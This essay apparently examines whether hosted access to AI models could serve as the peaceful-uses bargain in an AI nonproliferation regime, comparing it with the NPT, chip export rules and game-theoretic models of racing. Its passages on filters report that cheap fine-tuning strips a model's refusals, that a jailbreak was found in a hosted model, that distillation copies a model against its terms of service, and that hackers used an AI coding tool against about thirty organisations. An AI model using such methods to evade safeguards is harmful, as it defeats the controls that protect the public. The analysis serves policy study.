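# Can hosted access to AI models serve as the peaceful-uses bargain in AI nonproliferation?

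## The nuclear bargain and the AI proposal modelled on it

In a peaceful-uses bargain, a state gives up a dangerous use of a technology in exchange for help with its peaceful uses. The best-known example is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), to which nearly every state belongs. Most members have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and members with nuclear industries have promised to help the rest with civilian nuclear technology.

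Since about 2023, some researchers have proposed a similar trade for artificial intelligence (AI). States would agree not to build the most dangerous systems, or not to pass on the means to build them, and in return would share in the benefits of advanced AI. This could take the form of hosted access, in which people and companies in the recipient state use an advanced model over the internet while the provider keeps the model and the machines it runs on. The provider would give up very little, but it is less clear that the recipient would gain enough to justify making the commitment.

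### How the treaty trades

The idea of the trade predates the treaty. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower committed the United States to promoting civilian uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to spread nuclear energy and watch for its misuse.

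The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles, five of which set out the bargain. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other member joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

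Under Article I, the five promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, the other members promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make them, or seek help in making them.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA tries to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards apply to all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities, including material it produced itself. Exporters may not supply nuclear material, or the specialised equipment for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards.

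Article IV contains the peaceful-uses half of the bargain. Its first paragraph protects every party's "inalienable right" to pursue civilian nuclear energy without discrimination, as long as that party complies with Articles I and II. In the second paragraph, all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help agree to co-operate, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas. In Article VI, every party also promises to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

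Article II is the firmest of these promises because it is a flat prohibition backed by inspections. Articles IV and VI commit members only to co-operate and to negotiate, and they set no fuel quantity, price or deadline, and no remedy for a recipient whose supplier stops delivering. A dissatisfied member may, however, withdraw under Article X on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

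The treaty's forgotten Article V is its closest parallel to hosted access. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. Non-nuclear-weapon states could not own the explosives, so Article V promised them the benefits as a service, without discrimination and at a price that excluded research and development costs. The supplier would keep the explosive and do the excavation. No nuclear-weapon state ever carried out an explosion for another country under the article, so it provides no evidence of whether recipients would have accepted a service in place of the technology.

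### Why reactor fuel is the hard case

Most power reactors run on uranium in which 3 to 5 percent of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent. Raising that share is called enrichment, and plants usually do it by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium to around 90 percent to make material for a bomb.

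Reactor fuel, at 4 percent uranium-235, is also closer to weapons-grade uranium, at 90 percent, than the percentages suggest. In natural uranium, each atom of uranium-235 comes with about 140 others. At 4 percent it comes with 24, so enrichment has already removed most of the unwanted atoms. Making one kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort, if the plant leaves 0.3 percent of uranium-235 in its waste. About 128 of those units go into reaching 4 percent, so a state with an enrichment plant and a stock of reactor fuel has done two-thirds of the work. It can do that work lawfully and under inspection, then withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice.

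Imported fuel poses less risk when the state has no enrichment plant, because uranium enriched to 4 percent cannot make a nuclear explosion without further enrichment. Spent fuel contains plutonium, which can make one, but the state must first separate it in a reprocessing plant, the other facility that suppliers worry about. So the major suppliers have generally preferred to sell the fuel and keep enrichment at home.

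Recipients have two obvious complaints. The first is legal. Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) reads Article IV as covering "a full national nuclear fuel cycle", though other states dispute this. The second is that a seller can stop selling. Schemes such as the IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel respond to that worry.

### What an AI supplier can share

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware without its developer, and can retrain it to remove the filters meant to block harmful requests. Models whose weights are published are called open-weight models, and their developers cannot recall the copies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to such releases, based on demonstrated safety and the risk in context.

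AI chips are the specialised processors that train and run models. Their supply depends on a few companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Nvidia in the United States, which designs chips. A state that owns enough AI chips can train its own model.

Rented compute is time on someone else's AI chips, sold over the internet by cloud companies. The customer brings its own software and may train or run its own models. The provider can reduce or end the rental.

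With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers and the customer receives only its answers. The customer uses it through an app, a cloud service or an API, which lets the customer's own software query the model. The provider chooses the filters and can end the service.

In the nuclear comparison, chips and model weights correspond roughly to the enrichment plant, and hosted access corresponds to the fuel. Rented compute falls between the two, since it resembles renting time on someone else's centrifuges. The match is loose in one respect that affects the rest of the comparison, because a utility can stockpile fuel for next year, while users of a hosted model can't get next year's answers in advance.

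### The published proposals

The first versions gave little detail. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft agreement to limit the computing power used in training, has a one-sentence benefit clause, vaguer than Article IV, in which states promise to collaborate in good faith on "effective measures" to distribute the benefits of safe AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) outlined an international Collaborative that would spread access to advanced AI, and suggested that members might have to take part in a governance regime. It also cautioned that poor countries' obstacles to benefiting from AI "run much deeper than access alone".

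Five later works give enough detail to compare. The first, *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Klein and Patrick, 2024), was published by the Carnegie Endowment. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), published four months later, proposes a US-led coalition, and its title echoes Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government might offer other states, builds on O'Keefe. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) is a longer survey from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. The most recent is *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025), from the University of Oxford.

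| Proposal | What recipients would get | What they would give | Hosted access, chips or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klein and Patrick, Carnegie Endowment | Technologies, applications, compute, financing | Adherence to safety standards; no development or use of certain kinds | Lists them side by side |
| O'Keefe | Subsidised use of deployed models, help in adapting them, reserved capacity to run them, capacity-building at home, cash | Domestic safety rules for the most capable models; joint controls to keep high-risk AI from non-members | Leans towards hosted access; warns about compute and weights that a defector could keep |
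| *Sharing the AI Windfall* | Monitored access to unreleased US models, money, security help, a say in some decisions | Steps against the spread of weaponised AI; from rivals, a stop to some high-risk development | Favours API access where the supplier wants to be able to withdraw it |
| Dennis and colleagues | Compute, talent and data; use of models; a share of the proceeds | Participation in international efforts to reduce AI risk, if the supplier sets conditions | Weigh all of them; suggest controlled API access, at least at first, for frontier models |
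| Adan and colleagues | Redistributed gains, technology transfer, capacity-building | Non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities | Technology transfer in general; a companion post asks for open weights |

Klein and Patrick contrasted conditional access with a model from global health, in which funds such as Gavi, the vaccine alliance, widen supply and leave countries free to design their own programmes. They expected AI to end up between the two, with conditions milder than the NPT's, because nuclear energy has a clearer link to a catastrophic weapon than AI has to any one destabilising use. Their main doubt concerned competition. They argued that would-be nuclear recipients accepted strict terms because they had no other provider, whereas a state that dislikes Western terms for AI can turn to China. This overstates the monopoly on nuclear supply, since West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell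 Brazil a whole fuel cycle, including enrichment, but the point about China is still correct.

O'Keefe's plan is the fullest attempt at a package. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, share the benefits, and together keep outsiders from undercutting the arrangement. Benefit-sharing is meant to compensate states for the burdens of the other two commitments, but the leverage comes from the power to exclude a state from chips and data centres. That power would support the agreement as control of highly enriched uranium supports nuclear regulation, and a member that broke the rules would risk losing both frontier hardware and software. Hosted access is one of several options from which recipients would choose.

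O'Keefe raises, but does not resolve, the worry that a recipient state might accept chips and model weights, then break its promise and keep them. The benefits therefore have to be, in O'Keefe's words, "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection". Hosted access looks like the natural candidate, since the model runs on someone else's computers and the recipient has no chips or weights to keep.

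*Sharing the AI Windfall* proposes a bargain of this kind for AI. The United States could give allies monitored use of its unreleased models, and in return the allies would act at home against the spread of weaponised AI. Because the allies would have API access but not the weights, the United States could "cut off model access any time". The essay also lists ways a supplier could limit what it provides, such as offering a model one to three generations old or a narrow model for one field such as healthcare, filtering the answers, auditing use, or slowing the service. Each restriction lowers the supplier's risk but presumably also reduces what a recipient would agree to do in return.

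The same essay distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power between the two states roughly unchanged, from power-sharing, which changes it. A state asked to give up something as large as its own advanced AI programme may want power-sharing, for fear that the United States would later break the deal and leave it with little in return. On that view, hosted access might be enough to secure export rules or domestic regulation, but probably not to get China to stop its own frontier development.

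Dennis and colleagues are more cautious about the whole idea. They accept that a "Grand Bargain", with benefits conditional on joining efforts against shared risks, could draw in states that would otherwise stay out. But they also ask whether there is much to trade. In January 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT was available in all but seven UN member states, and a government has little reason to promise anything for a service that its citizens can already buy. An offer would have to be something the market does not supply, such as lower prices, reserved capacity or models that the developer has not released. GovAI's summary of the survey calls sharing access possibly "relatively tractable" but states no stronger preference. For immediate action, Dennis and colleagues recommend digital infrastructure and narrow applications for development, neither of them conditional on a bargain.

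The Oxford work takes a different approach. Adan and colleagues base their framework on non-proliferation, redistribution and technology transfer. A companion post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, written ahead of the February 2026 AI summit in India, draws on a workshop with experts from richer and poorer countries. *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) treats models, datasets and APIs as public goods, suggests credits for computing time, and recommends that the summit's signatories commit to open-weight models. Suppliers cannot withdraw weights once a developer has published them. This makes open weights attractive to recipients, but the hosted version of the bargain depends on the supplier being able to withdraw access.

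Hosted access is thus a minority position among people who want to share AI, and policy advice in Washington has treated hardware as the main source of leverage. In an article on replacing the Biden administration's rule on chip exports, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended using chips as leverage for deals with undecided states. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) came closer to proposing hosted access. It advised the US government to support access to useful AI applications abroad so as to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". Neither side would promise anything under that approach. The hope is that states with good applications will not want frontier compute of their own. In November 2026, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still proposed "controlled cross-border flows" of compute, algorithms, data and applications together,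 with no special place for hosted models.

### The argument in six premises

Many writers reject the nuclear comparison altogether. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and listed the common objections: AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapon, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the development, and people disagree about the risks. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that it is harder to deny people AI than nuclear technology. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two things are not closely alike, partly because it shows which nuclear policies would fail for AI and why. That seems right, and it means examining each part of the case for a hosted bargain separately. The case rests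 on six premises, and the objections apply more strongly to some than to others.

1. **Access gives recipients enough of what they want.** A government that wants better clinics and more productive firms may be content with answers from a foreign model. One that wants an AI industry of its own, or freedom from foreign suppliers, may not be.

2. **Access does not hand over the means to build what is restricted.** A shipment of reactor fuel does not teach anyone to enrich uranium. Answers from a strong model might do something of the kind, because a customer can train another model on them, a practice called distillation.

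3. **Supply is reliable.** ECFR's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, described access to AI as "fragile and reversible" and called for binding access rights and continuity clauses. Four months later, in June 2026, a US order took two models of the American company Anthropic offline worldwide.

4. **The terms are fair.** Or at least recipients have to find them fair enough to sign and to go on honouring. The NPT's division of states by a date in 1967 has caused growing resentment over the years, and an AI agreement that froze the present ranking of countries would invite the same complaint.

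5. **Use and restraint can be checked.** These are separate tasks. A provider may be able to see what a customer asks of a hosted model. It learns nothing that way about a data centre across town that never sends it a request, and that is where a state would break a promise not to train a model above a set capability.

6. **The exchange changes behaviour.** Many states have neither the money nor the wish to build frontier AI. A promise of restraint from one of them costs it nothing, and whatever it gets in return is aid.

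Some of these conflict with each other. A better model is more likely to satisfy a recipient, but it can also give more help to someone building a rival. A supplier likes hosted access because it can end the service at once, and a recipient might refuse to rely on it for the same reason. A binding guarantee of service would reassure the recipient but remove part of the supplier's means of enforcement.

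The premises also differ in how much harm would follow if they were false. If the sixth is false, suppliers will have offered benefits in return for restraint they would have had anyway, though some clinics and schools will be better off. The harm is greater if the second is false, because suppliers will then have helped spread the capability they set out to contain.

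## What hosted access hands over and what it keeps back

Suppliers already sell several arrangements that give customers more than a chat app but less than a full copy of a model. The table ranks them roughly by how hard it is for the supplier to take back what it has shared.

| Form | What the recipient can do | What it keeps after a cut-off | What the supplier can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in an app | Ask questions; get text, code or images | Saved answers and whatever people made with them | Requests, answers and the account behind them |
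| API | Build the model into its own software and send requests in bulk | The same, plus software that now needs another model | The same requests, but often not the people behind them |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Adjust a copy of the model with its own examples | The examples, but not the adjusted model | The examples as well as the requests |
| Model run by the provider inside the recipient's country | The same as with an API, while the data stays at home | Possibly a working model, if the provider has no remote control | Anything from every request to almost nothing |
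| Rented compute | Train and run models of its own | Any model it trained and copied out | Who rents, how many chips and for how long; usually not the work itself |
| Chips | Train and run models with no landlord | The chips, until they fail or fall behind | Very little after delivery |
| Weights | Run, copy and retrain the model, and strip out its filters | Everything | Nothing |

The order of the last two rows is debatable, because chips can train new models, whereas a set of weights is one model that becomes outdated. Weights still come last because the recipient can copy them for almost nothing and they never wear out.

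The app and the API can offer the same model, but the API lets software send requests day and night, and the supplier can no longer see who the end users are. A bank that builds a model into its customer service, for example, sends thousands of customers' questions under one account. If the supplier cuts off access, the bank still has its software and could connect it to a competitor's model with some rework.

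Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples, such as a country's court judgments. When a customer does this through an API, the provider stores and runs the adjusted model, so the recipient gets a better-fitting model without receiving a copy of it. The supplier's risk is that the model stops refusing harmful requests. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, warned that fine-tuning removes guardrails so cheaply that even companies that keep their weights private can promise governments little. Qi and colleagues had already demonstrated the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), using ten examples and less than 20 cents on OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with requests it had been refusing. A provider can read the examples and reject a suspicious set, but they found that innocent examples also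 weakened the refusals, though less, so the provider has to test the adjusted model too.

Some governments will not send their data abroad, so suppliers run models for them on machines inside the country. Google, for instance, sells a version of Gemini that runs on servers on the customer's premises with no internet connection. How much control the supplier keeps depends on the contract and the hardware. If its staff operate the machines from abroad, they can switch the model off as easily as they could at home. A disconnected model may keep working after the supplier orders a cut-off, and the supplier cannot read what people ask it. A government with secrets to protect will presumably want a disconnected model.

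A chip supplier's control largely ends at delivery. The United States has tried to extend that control by attaching conditions to sales. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on selling some advanced chips to China, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive. The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers so that barred parties do not use the chips remotely, but that screening is hard to verify. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Part of their evidence is that China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times the server exports to China that Taiwan records. They acknowledge that the customs category includes ordinary servers. The two governments also differ in how they count goods that pass through a third country,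 so the mismatch does not measure smuggling directly, but it suggests that suppliers have trouble tracking chips after selling them.

### How far a hosted model resembles fuel

A reactor uses up a fuel assembly in a few years. The utility then removes the assembly as intensely radioactive waste and cannot use it again.

A model's output, by contrast, remains usable after access ends. A program that a model wrote keeps running, and a health ministry that used a model to translate its treatment guidelines keeps the translation. This makes the benefits of hosted access somewhat more durable than critics of dependence might assume. A recipient that loses the service keeps the work already done but can get no more, which may be a grave loss if hospitals or tax offices have come to rely on the service.

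The more serious difference is that a hosted model can do dangerous work directly, whereas reactor fuel must go through another plant before it becomes dangerous. A fuel supplier therefore doesn't need to supervise the reactor hour by hour. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers never held the weights and used the model on Anthropic's computers, as any other customer would.

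In the same case, Anthropic noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. Hosts have an advantage here over fuel suppliers, which can stop the next shipment when they learn of a diversion but cannot disable the fuel already delivered. However, Anthropic acted after the intrusions had begun, and an intruder can copy a database quickly.

Unlike the safety of nuclear fuel, which depends mostly on the material itself, the safety of hosted access depends on the provider's continuing control. The provider loses most of that control if the model runs on a disconnected server in the recipient's capital.

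Another difficulty, according to AI Frontiers, is that AI's strategic value rises by degrees. Even one old nuclear weapon changes a country's standing, so the NPT could prohibit a single, recognisable thing. An AI agreement would have to set a capability limit and keep revising it as ordinary models caught up. The commentary allows that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might create a sharper divide by giving its first owner a lasting lead. Short of that, a hosted model just below the limit could be nearly as useful as one just above it. The recipient would then give up little by accepting the limit, but the supplier would be handing over most of what it wanted to restrict.

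### Civil and military use

Klyman and Piliero think the nuclear comparison fails for a more basic reason. They argue that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use, because a power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, but that AI has no such line. A system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that drafts a company's mass emails could write disinformation.

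Klyman and Piliero make the line between civilian and military nuclear technology look firmer than it is. Reprocessing has a civilian use, since France separates plutonium from spent fuel and puts it back into power reactors. They also describe US nuclear agreements with nearly 50 countries as exchanges of fuel for a promise not to enrich. Most of these agreements only require American consent before the partner enriches American-supplied material. The nuclear line is partly a convention about which plants to worry about, and it works because there are few such plants and inspectors can visit them. Their objection still holds, because a hosted service does safe and dangerous work with the same model on the same computers, rather than in separate plants.

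Defenders of hosted access reply that the provider can decide which uses to allow while people are using the model. It can train the model to refuse certain requests, screen requests and answers with other software, and offer different versions to different customers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes a layered defence that combines such technical measures with user vetting and government oversight. It is meant to make misuse harder, since no one can prevent it completely. The US government used tiered access in June 2026, when it let a list of named organisations and their foreign employees use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again after restricting it.

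Filters work best when the subject of a request is enough to show that it is dangerous. Hardly anyone has a legitimate need for instructions to make a nerve agent, so a provider can refuse nearly all such requests while turning away few honest users. Requests about software flaws are harder to filter, because an engineer who wants to repair a flaw and an intruder who wants to exploit it start with the same question. The provider then has to decide based on who is asking. It may be able to do that with a bank or a security company. But when the customer is a state, the hospital network and the intelligence service answer to the same government, and the provider has to trust that government not to let the intelligence service use the hospital network's access.

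No filter could distinguish many military uses of AI from civilian office work. AI Frontiers expects defence applications to consist largely of things like decision support, and armies also translate documents, write software and plan deliveries. A supplier that wants to deny a rival any military benefit would have to refuse to serve it at all.

The reply therefore works only for a modest version of the bargain, in which the supplier tries to prevent a few kinds of catastrophic misuse and accepts that the recipient's army will become more efficient. Even in this version, the filters can fail. The June dispute began when a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting past the filters, in Anthropic's Fable 5, and officials feared that attackers could use it. Anthropic answered, perhaps to reassure people about Fable 5, that the same jailbreak affected models that had been on the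 market for months. If so, other models' filters have the same weakness.

### Distillation

Customers can also use a model's permitted answers to build a rival through distillation. They take an existing model, often one with published weights, and train it on the answers so that it behaves more like the stronger model. The model being trained is called the student and the stronger one the teacher, and the customer never gets the teacher's weights. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over customers who distil someone else's model against the terms of service.

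Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers: MiniMax (more than 13 million), Moonshot AI (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). Anthropic did not offer Claude commercially in China, but that had not kept Chinese developers out. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

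Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips, so it has reasons to stress the threat. A count of exchanges is also weak evidence of how much ability moved from one model to another. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper of January 2025 has better evidence, from an experiment DeepSeek ran on its own model. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1, to train smaller open-weight models. The best known of these had 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), about a twentieth as many as R1.

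This student scored seven to ten percentage points below R1 on three tests: 72.6 percent against 79.8 in competition mathematics, 62.1 against 71.5 on graduate-level science questions, and 57.2 against 65.9 on programming problems. DeepSeek also trained a model of the same size by trial and error, without R1's solutions, and that model scored only 47 percent on the mathematics test. Size still mattered a good deal, since a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29 percent on the same test.

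These results probably overstate what an outsider could achieve through distillation. DeepSeek had R1's full written reasoning, whereas American providers generally show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning or hide it. The tests also covered mathematics, science and programming, where it is easy to select correct solutions for training the student. In an earlier study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the imitators' answers, but on tasks that the training data did not cover, the imitators closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. A distilled copy may therefore come close to the original in fields where its maker collected many good answers, but remain well behind elsewhere. The supplier may also have a better model by the time the copy is ready.

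For a peaceful-uses bargain, the size of the remaining gap may matter less than how little computing distillation needs. Several proposals would define restraint by the computing power used in training. A state could keep within such a limit and still obtain a much more capable model than its own training run would have produced, by distilling one that another country's developer had already trained. An agreement would also need a promise not to distil, or a limit on the finished model's capabilities.

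The risk of distillation also depends on the recipient. A country with no AI engineers or chips cannot distil a model, so giving it hosted access is about as safe as supplying reactor fuel. But a country with a capable AI industry could, and that is the kind of country whose restraint a supplier would most want to secure.

Providers can limit how many requests a customer sends, look for suspicious patterns and check who their customers are. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described American AI companies in November 2026 as clamping down on the methods that Chinese developers had relied on. But under a peaceful-uses bargain, a country that ran its schools and clinics on a hosted model would also send enormous numbers of requests, and capping them would reduce the benefit the supplier had promised.

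### Rented compute and the November 2026 rule

Rented compute is much closer in its effects to enrichment than to hosted access. The machines stay with the provider, as they do in hosted access, but the customer can download the weights at the end of a training run and keep using them after the rental ends, on any suitable chips it can find. The provider can stop a run halfway, which no supplier can do to a centrifuge plant on foreign soil, but only if it knows or suspects what the customer is training.

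Until November 2026, American export controls required a licence for a Chinese company to receive the best Nvidia chips, but the company could lawfully rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that selling computing power as a service fell outside its export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 then drew attention to the rentals, and by August 2026 a US agency was mapping them, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

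The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the terms of the new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule applies to data centres outside the United States that provide large amounts of computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China is the main target. Because the rule also covers companies whose parent is headquartered in these places, a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

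Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips must obtain a licence if they know that the chips will serve such customers above the threshold. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after the sale, its owner or operator needs a licence then. Data centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. Officials decide on licences case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users of online shops and social media.

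The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 H100s reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, notes that linked data centres count together if they share work as a single system, so a customer cannot stay under the threshold by spreading one training run across several connected sites.

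Frontier developers train on clusters of a hundred thousand chips or more, so 760 chips are too few to compete with them, but they are enough for much other work. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, on a variant of the H100 with the same processing speed. At that rate, 760 chips would complete the training in about five months. Distilling a stronger model into a smaller one takes far less computing. The rule therefore hinders building a frontier model from scratch but leaves AI companies to police distillation.

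Another gap, according to Nanos and colleagues, is that a Chinese company may still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The rule also deleted the Biden administration's export-control category for model weights when it scrapped a wider set of regulations that the government had never enforced. The early effects on the rental business nonetheless look substantial. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans. They estimate the value at stake for 2026 at about $11 billion or more.

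The rule also affects possible recipients in a peaceful-uses bargain. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the US government sees a higher risk there that chips will be passed on. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that chips for US-headquartered companies are exempt if the companies file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore keep building data centres in Indonesia and selling hosted models from them, while an Indonesian company that wants to own the same chips must wait for a licence. Commerce also threatened import restrictions and further licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion. A hosted bargain would separate using AI from owning the means to make it in much the same way, but the United States imposed this division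 on the five countries without negotiating an exchange.

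## When each side would accept the exchange

A recipient would accept hosted access in exchange for restraint only if it expected to be better off. A supplier would offer the exchange only if it valued the recipient's restraint more than what it would give up by helping. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, built a mathematical model of two states competing over AI to find out when both conditions can hold, using the NPT as their precedent. They marked the draft as preliminary, but it is probably still the most detailed account of how sharing technology could stop a race.

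### Sharing knowledge to stop a race

The two states are a leader and a laggard, and each builds up knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. In every round, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery brings economic benefits, which are larger if only one state has it. Enough discoveries lead to a breakthrough that Stafford and Trager call transformative AI, but neither state knows how many it will take. The first state to reach it gains in every later round, and the other state loses.

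Under the bargain, the laggard stops research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough to itself. No court or agency enforces the deal. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, the deal ends for good and the race resumes. The leader benefits because it is sure to finish first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both also suffer fewer accidents, since only the leader is experimenting.

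Whether the leader and the laggard would keep to the bargain depends on the size of the gap between them and on how much ordinary discoveries are worth. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard far enough behind gives up the race, sometimes even when the leader shares nothing. If they are worth more, the laggard would keep researching however far behind it was. A bargain may then be possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, and a leader far ahead would rather keep its discoveries because it expects to win anyway. In one of their numerical examples, the bargain works only when the gap is two discoveries. If ordinary discoveries are worth even more, the two sides race whatever the gap.

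Higher stakes can make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm from losing the race to a quarter in the same example, the laggard would accept the bargain whatever the gap, but the leader would no longer keep to it, whatever the gap. The leader had less reason to share because it had less to fear from a race.

The paper also considers a deal in which the leader pays the laggard money instead of sharing knowledge. A laggard that receives only money learns nothing, so it falls further behind, and the leader has less and less reason to keep paying. At some point the leader could stop without setting off a race. A laggard that foresees this will start racing earlier, while it still has a chance. The leader foresees that too, so the deal can unravel before it begins. Payments do work under some conditions, for instance when discoveries come slowly. But when discoveries come quickly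 and the breakthrough is far off, sharing knowledge can work even though payment fails.

Stafford and Trager mention API access only in a footnote to this discussion, as another way to compensate a laggard without showing it how the technology works, and do not model it separately. If hosted access behaves like a payment, it has the same weakness. While the recipient relies on the supplier, its ability to restart its own programme decays, and so does the supplier's reason to keep serving it. Learning from the hosted model through distillation would slow this decay and preserve some of the recipient's leverage, so the supplier would want to prevent it.

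If the deal breaks down, hosted access has the advantage of leaving the recipient with less than shared knowledge would. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a companion model in which a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Sharing knowledge would help it catch up sooner. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) models two countries that divide their resources between arms and production, and finds that the leader might also refuse to transfer a general-purpose technology in that setting. A leader that would never share its methods might still sell hosted access.

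Stafford and Trager think the NPT negotiations fit their model. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons, but states within reach of a bomb objected to a treaty that gave them nothing. The superpowers added promises on civilian technology before the UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that another scholar, Dane Swango, rejects the idea that the treaty was such a trade. They also acknowledge that the United States was willing to share nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty.

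The nuclear case matches the model less closely than claimed. The superpowers already had the bomb when they offered help with peaceful nuclear technology, whereas in the model the game ends once the leader has its breakthrough. The superpowers offered help because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons, and that fear lasted after they had the bomb themselves. An AI supplier would need a similarly lasting reason to keep its side of the bargain.

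### A worked example

The Stafford-Trager model has no third country that sells AI, and the leader never cuts off a laggard by accident or over an unrelated quarrel. A simpler calculation can include both possibilities, though all its numbers are invented.

Suppose hosted access is worth 100 a year to the recipient (B). If the supplier cuts off access even though the recipient has kept its promise, the recipient loses that benefit and also suffers 150 in disruption (L), because its hospitals and offices rely on the service. The recipient's best alternative, which doesn't require the promise, is worth 40 a year (A).

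If the chance of such a cut-off in any year is p, the deal is worth (1 − p) × 100 − p × 150 on average, or 100 − 250p. The recipient accepts if this is more than 40, the value of its alternative, so p must be below (B − A)/(B + L) = 60/250 = 0.24, or about one undeserved cut-off every four years. If the alternative improves to 70, the limit falls to 0.12, or about one every eight years.

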